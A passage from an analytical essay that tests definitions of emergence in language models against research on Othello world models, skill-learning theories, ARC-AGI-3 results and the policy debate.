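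Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and then tested it on such games. It predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

Next they tested whether the model's activations encoded the state of the board. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong, so the board information came mostly from training the network, not from the probe.

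A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. If the model relied on this internal board, its predictions should fit the altered position. They compared the predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted both wrong and missing moves. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

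Li and colleagues needed a complicated probe because they tried to read each disc as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model uses a much simpler code, which labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A black disc's label therefore changes every turn, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains. Using this code, researchers could read the board with a linear probe and alter the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a pattern of activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiments to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

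The internal board looks like a good example of coarse-graining. Many different sequences of moves lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so a model that represents the board can ignore the order of the earlier moves. But Krakauer and colleagues cite a later study that found a large "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each deal with a small part of the board, instead of one compact procedure. They also say there is only weak evidence that the internal board causes the model's predictions.

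The second doubt seems too strong, given how closely the predictions followed the altered boards. The first is more serious, but it concerns how the model works out the board, not whether it uses the board afterwards. A person could fill in a map using hundreds of unrelated tricks and still navigate by the map alone. If later layers rely on the board in this way, it is still a useful summary, even though the model as a whole has no simple description. This would be enough for emergence if Krakauer and colleagues require only a compact summary, but not if they require a compact mechanism for producing it, and their conditions can be read either way.

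The claim has almost nothing to do with scale, since Li and colleagues did not compare model sizes or report a sudden improvement. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), another team found a linear representation of the board even in models with one layer and one attention head, though it became stronger in deeper models. The board representation is emergent in the sense that nobody supplied it to the model, but that does not make legal play an emergent ability under Wei and colleagues' definition.

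### Curves reveal little about mechanisms

In modular addition, the score rose suddenly even though internal progress was gradual. Sudden internal changes can also add up to a smooth score. Baherwani and colleagues cite a theory called the quantization model, according to which language models learn many separate skills abruptly but at different times. If a model learns 1,000 equally important skills one at a time, each appears in a single step but raises average performance by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the average looks smooth. Induction heads are unusual because copying helps with so much text that their formation noticeably affects the average.

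A finer metric therefore can't settle whether a network has reorganised itself. It might reveal a mechanism that forms slowly, as restricted loss did, but it might also average over many sudden changes and hide them. Improvement in an earlier skill doesn't show that the final mechanism is already forming, either. Chen and colleagues mention BIG-bench's checkmate-in-one task, which only large models could do, although smaller models had already been getting steadily better at making legal moves. Knowing the legal moves is probably a prerequisite for finding checkmate, but it isn't the same ability.

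None of these studies traced an ability on Wei and colleagues' list to a new internal organisation that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The closest they come to a comparison across sizes is the finding that induction heads need two layers in an ordinary transformer, which even a tiny language model can have. Researchers also tend to pick tasks whose mechanisms they can guess in advance, such as copying or arithmetic, so their successes are weak evidence of how often complex abilities depend on simple mechanisms.

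Larger models have been much harder to explain. Krakauer and colleagues say that relatively little is known about such structures in large language models. The enormous causal graph they cite as evidence against emergence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, Anthropic researchers found "massive complexity" even when a model responded in relatively simple contexts. Even translating such a model's internal activity into readable text wouldn't show that a few variables are enough to predict its answers.

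This complexity suggests that some impressive abilities may have no compact mechanism, but frontier models could still contain compact mechanisms that nobody has found. Nanda and colleagues' network also looked like just a large collection of numbers before they found the five waves. For most abilities of frontier models, nobody yet knows whether they are emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense.

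## Which abilities count under each definition?

The tables below apply seven definitions of emergence to six abilities: copying by induction heads, three-digit addition, passing the MMLU exam, benefiting from chain-of-thought prompting, representing an Othello board, and playing the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in 2026. Researchers understand copying by induction heads better than almost any other ability of a language model, but it barely counts as emergent under the standard definition because even a two-layer model can copy. Three-digit addition is a textbook case under that definition, although nobody has shown that GPT-3 has a compact mechanism for it.

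Whether an ability counts depends on how one reads each definition. Here, an ability is "present only at scale" if the larger models in a series have it and the smaller ones don't. An improvement is "sharp" only if it stays steep under a finer metric. Whether an ability is predictable depends on the prediction method, so the table lists the method. "Not trained for" means that the training data contained no examples of the ability.

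| Ability | Present only at scale | Sharp | Unpredictable | Not trained for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | Yes: six GPT-3 models score under 1%, the largest 80% | Cannot be decided: needs models between 13 and 175 billion parameters | Yes, if one extends the scores | No: the text contained sums, though few of those in the test |
| MMLU | Yes: models with about 10 billion parameters do no better than guessing | Cannot be decided: needs closely spaced models from one family | Yes, if one extends the scores; no, if one finetunes smaller models | Cannot be decided: needs a search of secret training data |
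| Benefit of chain-of-thought | Yes: it helps LaMDA only from 68 billion parameters | Cannot be decided: needs more models near that size | Yes, if one extends the scores | Cannot be decided: needs a search for worked solutions in the data |
| Copying | No: two layers are enough | Yes, during training, even when measured by loss | No: a forecast from an earlier internal change worked in small networks | No: ordinary text often repeats itself |
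| Othello board | No: even a one-layer model has a version of it | Cannot be decided: needs measurements throughout training | Cannot be decided: needs a forecast made before the board forms | Yes: the data contained only lists of moves |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Cannot be decided: needs models that differ only in scale | Cannot be decided, for the same reason | Cannot be decided: needs a forecast by a stated method | Cannot be decided: needs the training data |

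In the second table, a change is a phase transition only if it becomes narrower as the system grows. "Weakly emergent" has Bedau's meaning, that the behaviour can be derived only by running the network. Internal coarse-graining requires that the behaviour depend on a few variables.

| Ability | Phase transition | Weakly emergent | Internal coarse-graining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | Cannot be decided: needs curves for many sizes and numbers of digits | Yes: nobody knows a shortcut to GPT-3's answers | Cannot be decided: needs experiments inside GPT-3 |
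| MMLU | Cannot be decided: needs an order parameter | Yes: no known shortcut | Cannot be decided: needs variables that explain answers across subjects |
| Benefit of chain-of-thought | Cannot be decided: needs an order parameter | Yes: no known shortcut | Cannot be decided: needs a mechanism that explains the benefit |
| Copying | Cannot be decided: needs a check that the change narrows in larger systems | No: the copying rule gives the answer | Yes, in small models |
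| Othello board | Cannot be decided: needs curves over training or size | Yes: no known shortcut to the network's board | Yes, if a compact summary is enough; no, if the network must also compute it in a compact way |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Cannot be decided: needs an order parameter | Yes: no known shortcut | Cannot be decided: needs access to the weights |

### Which definitions agree?

Under weak emergence, all six abilities count except copying, whose mechanism people understand well enough to work out the model's answer themselves. None of the six yet counts under the definition based on phase transitions, because there are no experiments showing that the change becomes narrower as the system grows.

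Addition, MMLU and chain-of-thought prompting count as emergent under both the presence-at-scale and unpredictability definitions, but only if forecasts are made solely by extending the scores of smaller models. Those scores are flat, so the ability appears absent in smaller models and extending the scores doesn't predict that it will appear in larger ones.

Whether an ability requires scale is independent of whether the training data contained it. Addition requires scale in the GPT-3 series, though the training text included sums. Representing the Othello board does not require scale, and the training data did not include boards. Copying does not require scale either, but the training data included examples of it.

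The definitions based on scale and on internal variables might agree more often if researchers had studied the internals of more models. Nobody has established the mechanisms behind the abilities in the table that clearly depend on scale, while the best-understood mechanism, copying, needs almost no scale. Berti and colleagues describe two studies that begin to address this gap. In one, Chen and colleagues found that language models doing multi-digit arithmetic represent partial results digit by digit in their hidden states. These partial results are the same sort of variable as a carry. The representations became less reliable for longer sums.

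The other study, by Yang and colleagues, examined abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. Attention heads in early layers turned words into abstract variables, heads in middle layers continued the pattern, and later heads turned the predicted variable back into a word. The researchers' decoder identified the variable with over 98% accuracy, even for words they had not used to build it. They found this mechanism in models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion, lacked a robust version and did badly at the task. This ability is the best candidate so far for satisfying both definitions. But GPT-2 is also much older than the other models and learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show that size made the difference.

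Even when a benchmark clearly meets or fails a definition, its average score can hide differences between questions and subjects. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Wu and Lo that divided MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. On hard questions, performance fell with scale before it rose. On easy ones, it rose early, dipped, and then rose again. These trends cancelled out, keeping the average flat until both pointed upwards. "MMLU is absent in small models" is therefore true of the average score, but small models may still have improved on some questions. Gains also vary by subject. Wei and colleagues found that the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models improved most over the 7-billion-parameter versions in the humanities and social sciences, and least in science and mathematics.

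### Two tasks with conflicting labels

The 2022 papers sometimes classify the same task differently. According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-bench team named figure-of-speech detection, modified arithmetic and periodic elements (identifying chemical elements) as tasks with high breakthroughness. Wei and colleagues also classify the first two as emergent, but list periodic elements as a task on which performance rises smoothly.

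The metric probably explains part of this conflict, since the BIG-bench team reportedly found that the jumps disappeared under metrics that give partial credit. The definitions also differ on chance performance. Breakthroughness ignores the chance level, whereas Wei and colleagues required small models to score near chance. Suppose six models score 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 60% on open-ended questions. The total gain is 50 points and the median step is 2, so breakthroughness is 25. But someone sorting curves by eye under the 2022 rule could not call the task emergent, because even the smallest model scores well above chance. The nearest remaining category would be "smoothly increasing." Different model families could also contribute to the conflict, because Wei and colleagues looked at PaLM as well as older models.

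It is also unclear whether 25 is a high value. Schaeffer and colleagues used a cut-off of 100 for possible emergence, but Berti and colleagues consider this too strict and suggest that values between 20 and 100 might qualify. In their own example, four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90% seem to show a jump, but the formula gives only 8.5, which is below that range, so it is hard to choose a cut-off.

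Berti and colleagues later cite Wei and colleagues for the claim that performance on the periodic elements task jumped even under partial credit. But Wei and colleagues tested partial credit only on tasks they had classified as emergent, which did not include periodic elements.

The conflict over TruthfulQA has more to do with the models and the format of the test. Wei and colleagues call performance on a multiple-choice version emergent, with the largest Gopher model scoring more than 20 percentage points above chance. They list the BIG-bench version, which was tested on other model families, as uncorrelated with scale. On the original benchmark, larger GPT-3 models were instead more likely to repeat common falsehoods.

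GPT-3 fails on the benchmark partly because the benchmark's developers selected questions adversarially against it. Its failure therefore doesn't show that it is less truthful in general than Gopher, which the questions were not selected against. No experiment has separated the effect of the model family from that of the format, so it is not safe to conclude that truthfulness emerges at 280 billion parameters. However, there is good evidence that Gopher began to beat chance on the multiple-choice version somewhere between 7 and 280 billion parameters.

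### ARC-AGI-3

Wei and colleagues listed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the first benchmark in the ARC series, among the tasks that no model could do. GPT-6.2 now scores 98.5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-3 is harder because it consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans.

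Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an article on the making of the benchmark, reports that no model from the largest AI companies had reached 1% when it launched in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. All of these results come from the standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on an adapted setup.

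The setups differ in their harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

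| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 99.9% across the twelve conditions. If an ability counted as present only above 50%, the model would have it in nine conditions and lack it in three, with no change in scale.

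An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also scored higher after a change of settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming low scores on the test, but ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

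The harness doesn't explain the whole improvement, since scores on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 70.3%. Scale may not explain the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Without the models' sizes and training compute, outsiders cannot rank them by scale, let alone hold the training method fixed.

Comparing two of Anthropic's models comes closer to what the standard definition requires. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% in September 2026, and Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, scored 2.82% nine days later. This looks like an ability that only the larger model has, but the two may also differ in training data, reinforcement learning or test settings.

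Entries in a public competition cast doubt on any fixed size threshold. ARC Prize (2026) describes the winner of an early round as a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python programs. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the same team, Tufa Labs, won the final competition with 72.56%, and that all the winning entries can run offline. Tufa Labs' score was slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's on the standard harness. But the entrants designed their systems for this benchmark and gave them tools, so the scores measure each model together with the program around it.

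The other definitions do little better. ARC Prize, which developed the benchmark, had expected AI systems to still need more actions than people even after learning to solve the games, but GPT-6 Astra on the adapted harness needed fewer than the median human on 96% of levels. That mistaken expectation is weaker evidence of unpredictability than the failure of a specified forecasting method would be. ARC Prize also observed that frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as humans once they have worked out a game's mechanics. The ability may therefore appear abruptly in each game, but that doesn't show how sharply the average across games rises with scale.

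GPT-6 Astra's notes are the most interesting evidence of coarse-graining. The model recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, in which a single line could describe the state of a whole level. Researchers could alter a note and check whether the model's next moves changed to match, much as they altered the Othello model's internal representation of the board. If the moves did change to match, that would show that the model relies on a compact description of the game, though one written in text. Krakauer and colleagues' definition would still require finding the corresponding variables inside the network.

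## Does calling an ability emergent predict or explain anything?

Calling three-digit addition an emergent ability of GPT-3, in the standard sense, means that the larger GPT-3 models can add three-digit numbers and the smaller ones can't. It doesn't imply that the improvement was steep, that the largest model adds by a general method, or that another company's model will learn to add at the same size. The label also doesn't explain why the largest model can add, since it only restates that this model can and the smaller ones can't.

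A label can be useful for prediction without explaining anything. Doctors could predict the course of measles from its rash long before anyone knew about viruses. "Emergent" would be useful in this way if emergent abilities shared properties beyond those that define them, because researchers could then predict those properties from the label.

### Which kinds of task are emergent?

Wei and colleagues looked for such a pattern but found no clear trend. BIG-bench contributors had tagged their tasks with keywords such as "common sense" and "multilingual". For each keyword with at least five tasks, the researchers calculated the share of tasks they had labelled emergent. The share was highest for analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Logical and causal reasoning did not stand out. The share was relatively low for arithmetic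 and mathematics, which the researchers had not expected because some of the first examples of emergence were arithmetic tasks.

This test was weak and could have missed a real pattern. Most keywords had fewer than 20 tasks, and for a keyword with only five, relabelling one task changes the share by 20 percentage points. The share for arithmetic may also be low partly because people wrote five versions of "simple arithmetic", and each counts as a separate task that isn't emergent.

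The tasks that no model could do followed a clearer pattern. Of 13 visual reasoning tasks, 8 had flat curves, which is unsurprising for models that read only text. Flat curves were also common for tasks that involved computer code, long inputs or several steps. These keywords are some guide to what the models of 2022 lacked.

### What became of the unsolved tasks?

Wei and colleagues called the 45 flat tasks candidates for future emergence. This prediction is hard to prove wrong because it specifies no date, scale or training method, and they add that some abilities may never emerge. We can still check what happened to particular tasks.

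In "checkmate in one", a model has to find the move that ends a chess game. Wei and colleagues listed it as a task that no model could do, although Chen and colleagues describe it as one that only large models could do. By 2025 the best models could very probably do it. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 models on 3,500 chess questions in five categories. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 answered 97% of the rules questions correctly, including ones that required listing every move that gives check. It scored 40% on judging who was ahead and 79.3% overall. To reach that overall score, even with perfect scores in two of the other categories, it must have solved more than half of the short tactical puzzles, many of which require looking more than one move ahead.

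Models did less well at harder chess. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move, and no leading model reached 40% when it came out in December 2025. Two of the five human players who tried a sample of 20 puzzles scored 75%. In the same month, *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models by their games against an opponent that moved at random, which suggests that many still had trouble getting through a whole game.

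Scale accounts for only part of the progress. Wen and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones from the same family, but GPT-5 scored 44.0% with reasoning switched off, 35 points lower than with it on. Someone who read "candidate for future emergence" as a prediction that a big enough model would find the checkmate would have missed the effect of reasoning.

The evidence on "multistep arithmetic" is less direct. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, and a model that can do advanced mathematics can surely do a few sums in sequence. Wei and colleagues also suggested an explanation for this task. If a problem takes 30 steps, each using the result of the one before, a model that answers immediately may need at least about 30 layers. A model that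 writes out its working avoids this limit, because every new token starts another pass through all the layers. This explanation makes testable predictions that don't depend on whether multistep arithmetic is called emergent. For example, written working should help more with long chains of steps than with single sums.

People now routinely use language models for "program synthesis", and Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 by how well they do much larger software engineering tasks. OpenAI's method for forecasting coding ability could not have predicted from a flat curve when this would happen, because it works only when small models sometimes succeed. GPT-6.2 also solves nearly all of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, another task on the list.

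At least these four candidates did well. But anyone who assumed that AI would keep improving would have made the same prediction. To show that the label added information, a study would have to compare the flat tasks with others on which the models of 2022 also did badly, and find that the flat ones later improved more abruptly or at a more predictable scale.

### Why combinations of skills follow single skills

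A theory of how models acquire skills could do better than a list. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, derive one from the scaling law for loss. They start from a law fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens:

$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

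The 1.61 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The rest is excess loss, which roughly halves when $N$ and $D$ both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal argue that a model's misunderstandings show up as excess loss. For example, a human reader knows who "they" are in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model that gives the councilmen and the demonstrators equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on that question, all of it excess.

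The theory assumes that understanding a short text takes several skills, drawn at random from a large set. It treats a mistake on a text as a mistake in every skill the text needs. Suppose each text needs eight skills and the model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. The mistakes might be concentrated on a few skills, but only up to a limit. Arora and Goyal's theorem implies that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of 31% or less.

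Suppose we scale the model up until it makes mistakes on only 5% of texts, then join the texts in random pairs. A joined text contains a mistake if either half does, so at most 10% of them do. Each joined text needs 16 random skills, or eight random pairs of skills. These are the same numbers as before, with pairs in place of single skills, so the same guarantee applies, and at least 80% of pairs of skills have an error rate of 31% or less.

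Another tenfold increase in parameters and data extends the same guarantee to sets of four skills, and a further tenfold increase extends it to sets of eight. Each of these steps takes about a hundred times as much compute. If there are 10,000 skills, there are 10³² ways to choose eight of them in order. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens cannot have seen most of these combinations, yet the theory implies that it will be competent at most of them. This is a reason not to be surprised when a model combines skills in a way that no training text did.

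Arora and Goyal prefer to call this "slow emergence", since competence improves gradually in their theory. Emergence in this sense has little to do with sharpness and doesn't require small models to perform at chance. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) points out that some definitions in theories of this kind involve no phase transition. It proposes a definition that does, in which a model can combine a set of skills only if a graph contains a path between every two of them, much as in percolation.

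Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that a model needs about ten times the parameters and data to handle most pairs of skills as well as a smaller model handles single skills. It can't predict when a model will find checkmates, because it doesn't identify the skills that checkmate requires, and its guarantee covers most combinations of skills without specifying which ones. It also assumes that texts mix skills at random. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as science or code, but they can't predict how fast the loss falls on each.

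### Many small jumps and one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, address a different puzzle, which is how loss can fall smoothly while single abilities jump. This is the theory that Baherwani and colleagues cited when they found abrupt changes in small models. It makes three assumptions:

- What a model learns consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it either has or lacks.
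- Models learn the most useful skills first.
- How often text calls for a skill follows a power law, so that a few skills are needed constantly and most very rarely.

If the $k$-th most common skill is needed with probability $p_k$, and the model has learned the first $n$ skills, then

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}, \qquad L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

For a simple example, let $\alpha$ be 1, and let the loss on a text be 1 if the model lacks the skill it needs and 0 if it has it. The average loss is then:

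| Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

Only about 6 texts in 100,000 need the hundredth skill. When the model learns it, the loss on those texts drops from 1 to 0, but the average loss over all texts falls by just 1%. A plot of only the average loss would show a smooth power law.

The theory also links a skill's rarity to the scale at which it appears. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the hundredth most common skill needs a model ten times as large as the tenth does. If a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill, it will learn the hundredth after about 16 million texts. Such calculations could predict when an ability will appear, but only if we first knew how often text requires it.

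Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask required a small network to compute whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks and the training data grew, while each subtask went from unsolved to solved at a particular scale, generally with the more common ones first. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work in data designed to fit it.

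The pattern is less clear in real text. The researchers measured how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. They suggest that most predictions depend on many skills at once, and borrow the word "polygenic" from genetics, where it describes traits that depend on many genes. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a sudden drop can count as one skill and a gradual one as several. Testing it properly would require identifying the skills independently of the loss curves. Neubig notes that the skills researchers extract for this purpose often don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

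*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. If $\alpha$ is 1, the theory implies that the hundredth skill takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first. Under one of the paper's alternatives, it takes only 100 times as long, which seems to fit published scaling laws better.

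The theory only partly explains emergence. It explains why sudden changes are invisible in the average, but it assumes that skills appear suddenly and doesn't explain why they do.

### A curriculum nobody wrote

Neubig's team found that different models learn skills in much the same order. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on 91 short tasks at intervals during training. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned copying first, then changing between capital and small letters, then grammatical forms, then translation. They learned two- and three-step sums, such as "start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4", late in training.

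In this study, a task emerges when accuracy first passes a fixed threshold, 80% in the main analysis. This is close to the standard definition, but uses training time instead of model size. Accuracy can rise gradually, and the team say they care about the order in which tasks emerge, not how sharply they do. They could have written "learned" instead of "emerged" without changing any result.

The correlation depends on the cut-off, however. When the team dated each task to the point where a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the average correlation between models fell from 0.81 to about 0.5. They attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach half of their own best score without being any good at the task. That is a sensible reason to prefer the fixed threshold, but it also means that the shared order is the order in which models become competent at tasks, not the order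 in which they start to improve.

In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task emerged no earlier than either of its components. This is unsurprising, since a model can hardly write "RUNNING" without knowing that the word is "running". The chained task emerged before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. All 3 of those involve giving the first letter of a word, which suggests that the isolated version of that task was harder for some reason unrelated to the skill.

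In their most ambitious test, the researchers predicted the learning curve of each held-out chained task from the curves of similar tasks. They judged similarity by the model's internal activations, averaged over its correct answers on each task. The average R² (the share of the variation that the prediction captures, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across the nine models. The predictions were off by an average of 24 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers used only the simple tasks, and by about 10 when they also used the other chained tasks.

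This is good evidence that a model's internal organisation reflects the order in which it learned, but it is weaker as a forecast. The method needs activations from correct answers, so it works only for tasks the model can already do, and the team dropped tasks whose scores hardly changed during training. It can reconstruct when a model learned a task, but it can't predict whether a model will learn one. The shared order is more useful for prediction. If a new model can translate but can't yet do two-step sums, its developer has some reason to expect the sums next. So far, this holds only for simple tasks and fairly small models.

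### Emergence in policy

In an explainer for policymakers, CSET warns that abilities which appear suddenly and unpredictably could create threats before anyone has time to prepare. It distinguishes this sense of "emergent" from the older one, which applies to every ability of a neural network and so can't be used to identify the dangerous ones.

The warning depends on abilities being unpredictable, whether or not they appear suddenly. A developer that knew a year ahead that its next model would be able to break into computer networks could prepare, even if the ability appeared all at once. An ability that improved smoothly could be just as dangerous as one that jumped if nobody tested for it.

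Several of CSET's other points don't depend on emergence in any sense and would hold even if every ability improved in a straight line. Tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and a new way of prompting can improve a model long after its release. Testing can also be slow. A RAND Corporation experiment on whether language models helped people plan biological attacks came almost a year after GPT-4's release. Groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours on the plans, and the models did not seem to help.

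Official use of the word has been less careful. CSET reports that the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives described the 2022 paper as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", referring to the 2023 critique by Schaeffer and colleagues. That description makes sense only if "emergent" means sudden or unpredictable. The critique did not show that small models can add, so it did not undermine the standard definition. It also did not show that anyone could have foreseen the jumps, so it doesn't support a policymaker who takes "debunked" to mean that no surprises should be expected.

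Wei and colleagues wrote that risks which grow with scale matter whether or not they count as emergent, so their case for caution doesn't depend on their definition. One of their examples is that larger models memorise more of their training data. If that data includes someone's medical records, the patient's privacy is at risk whether memorisation increased gradually or suddenly with scale.
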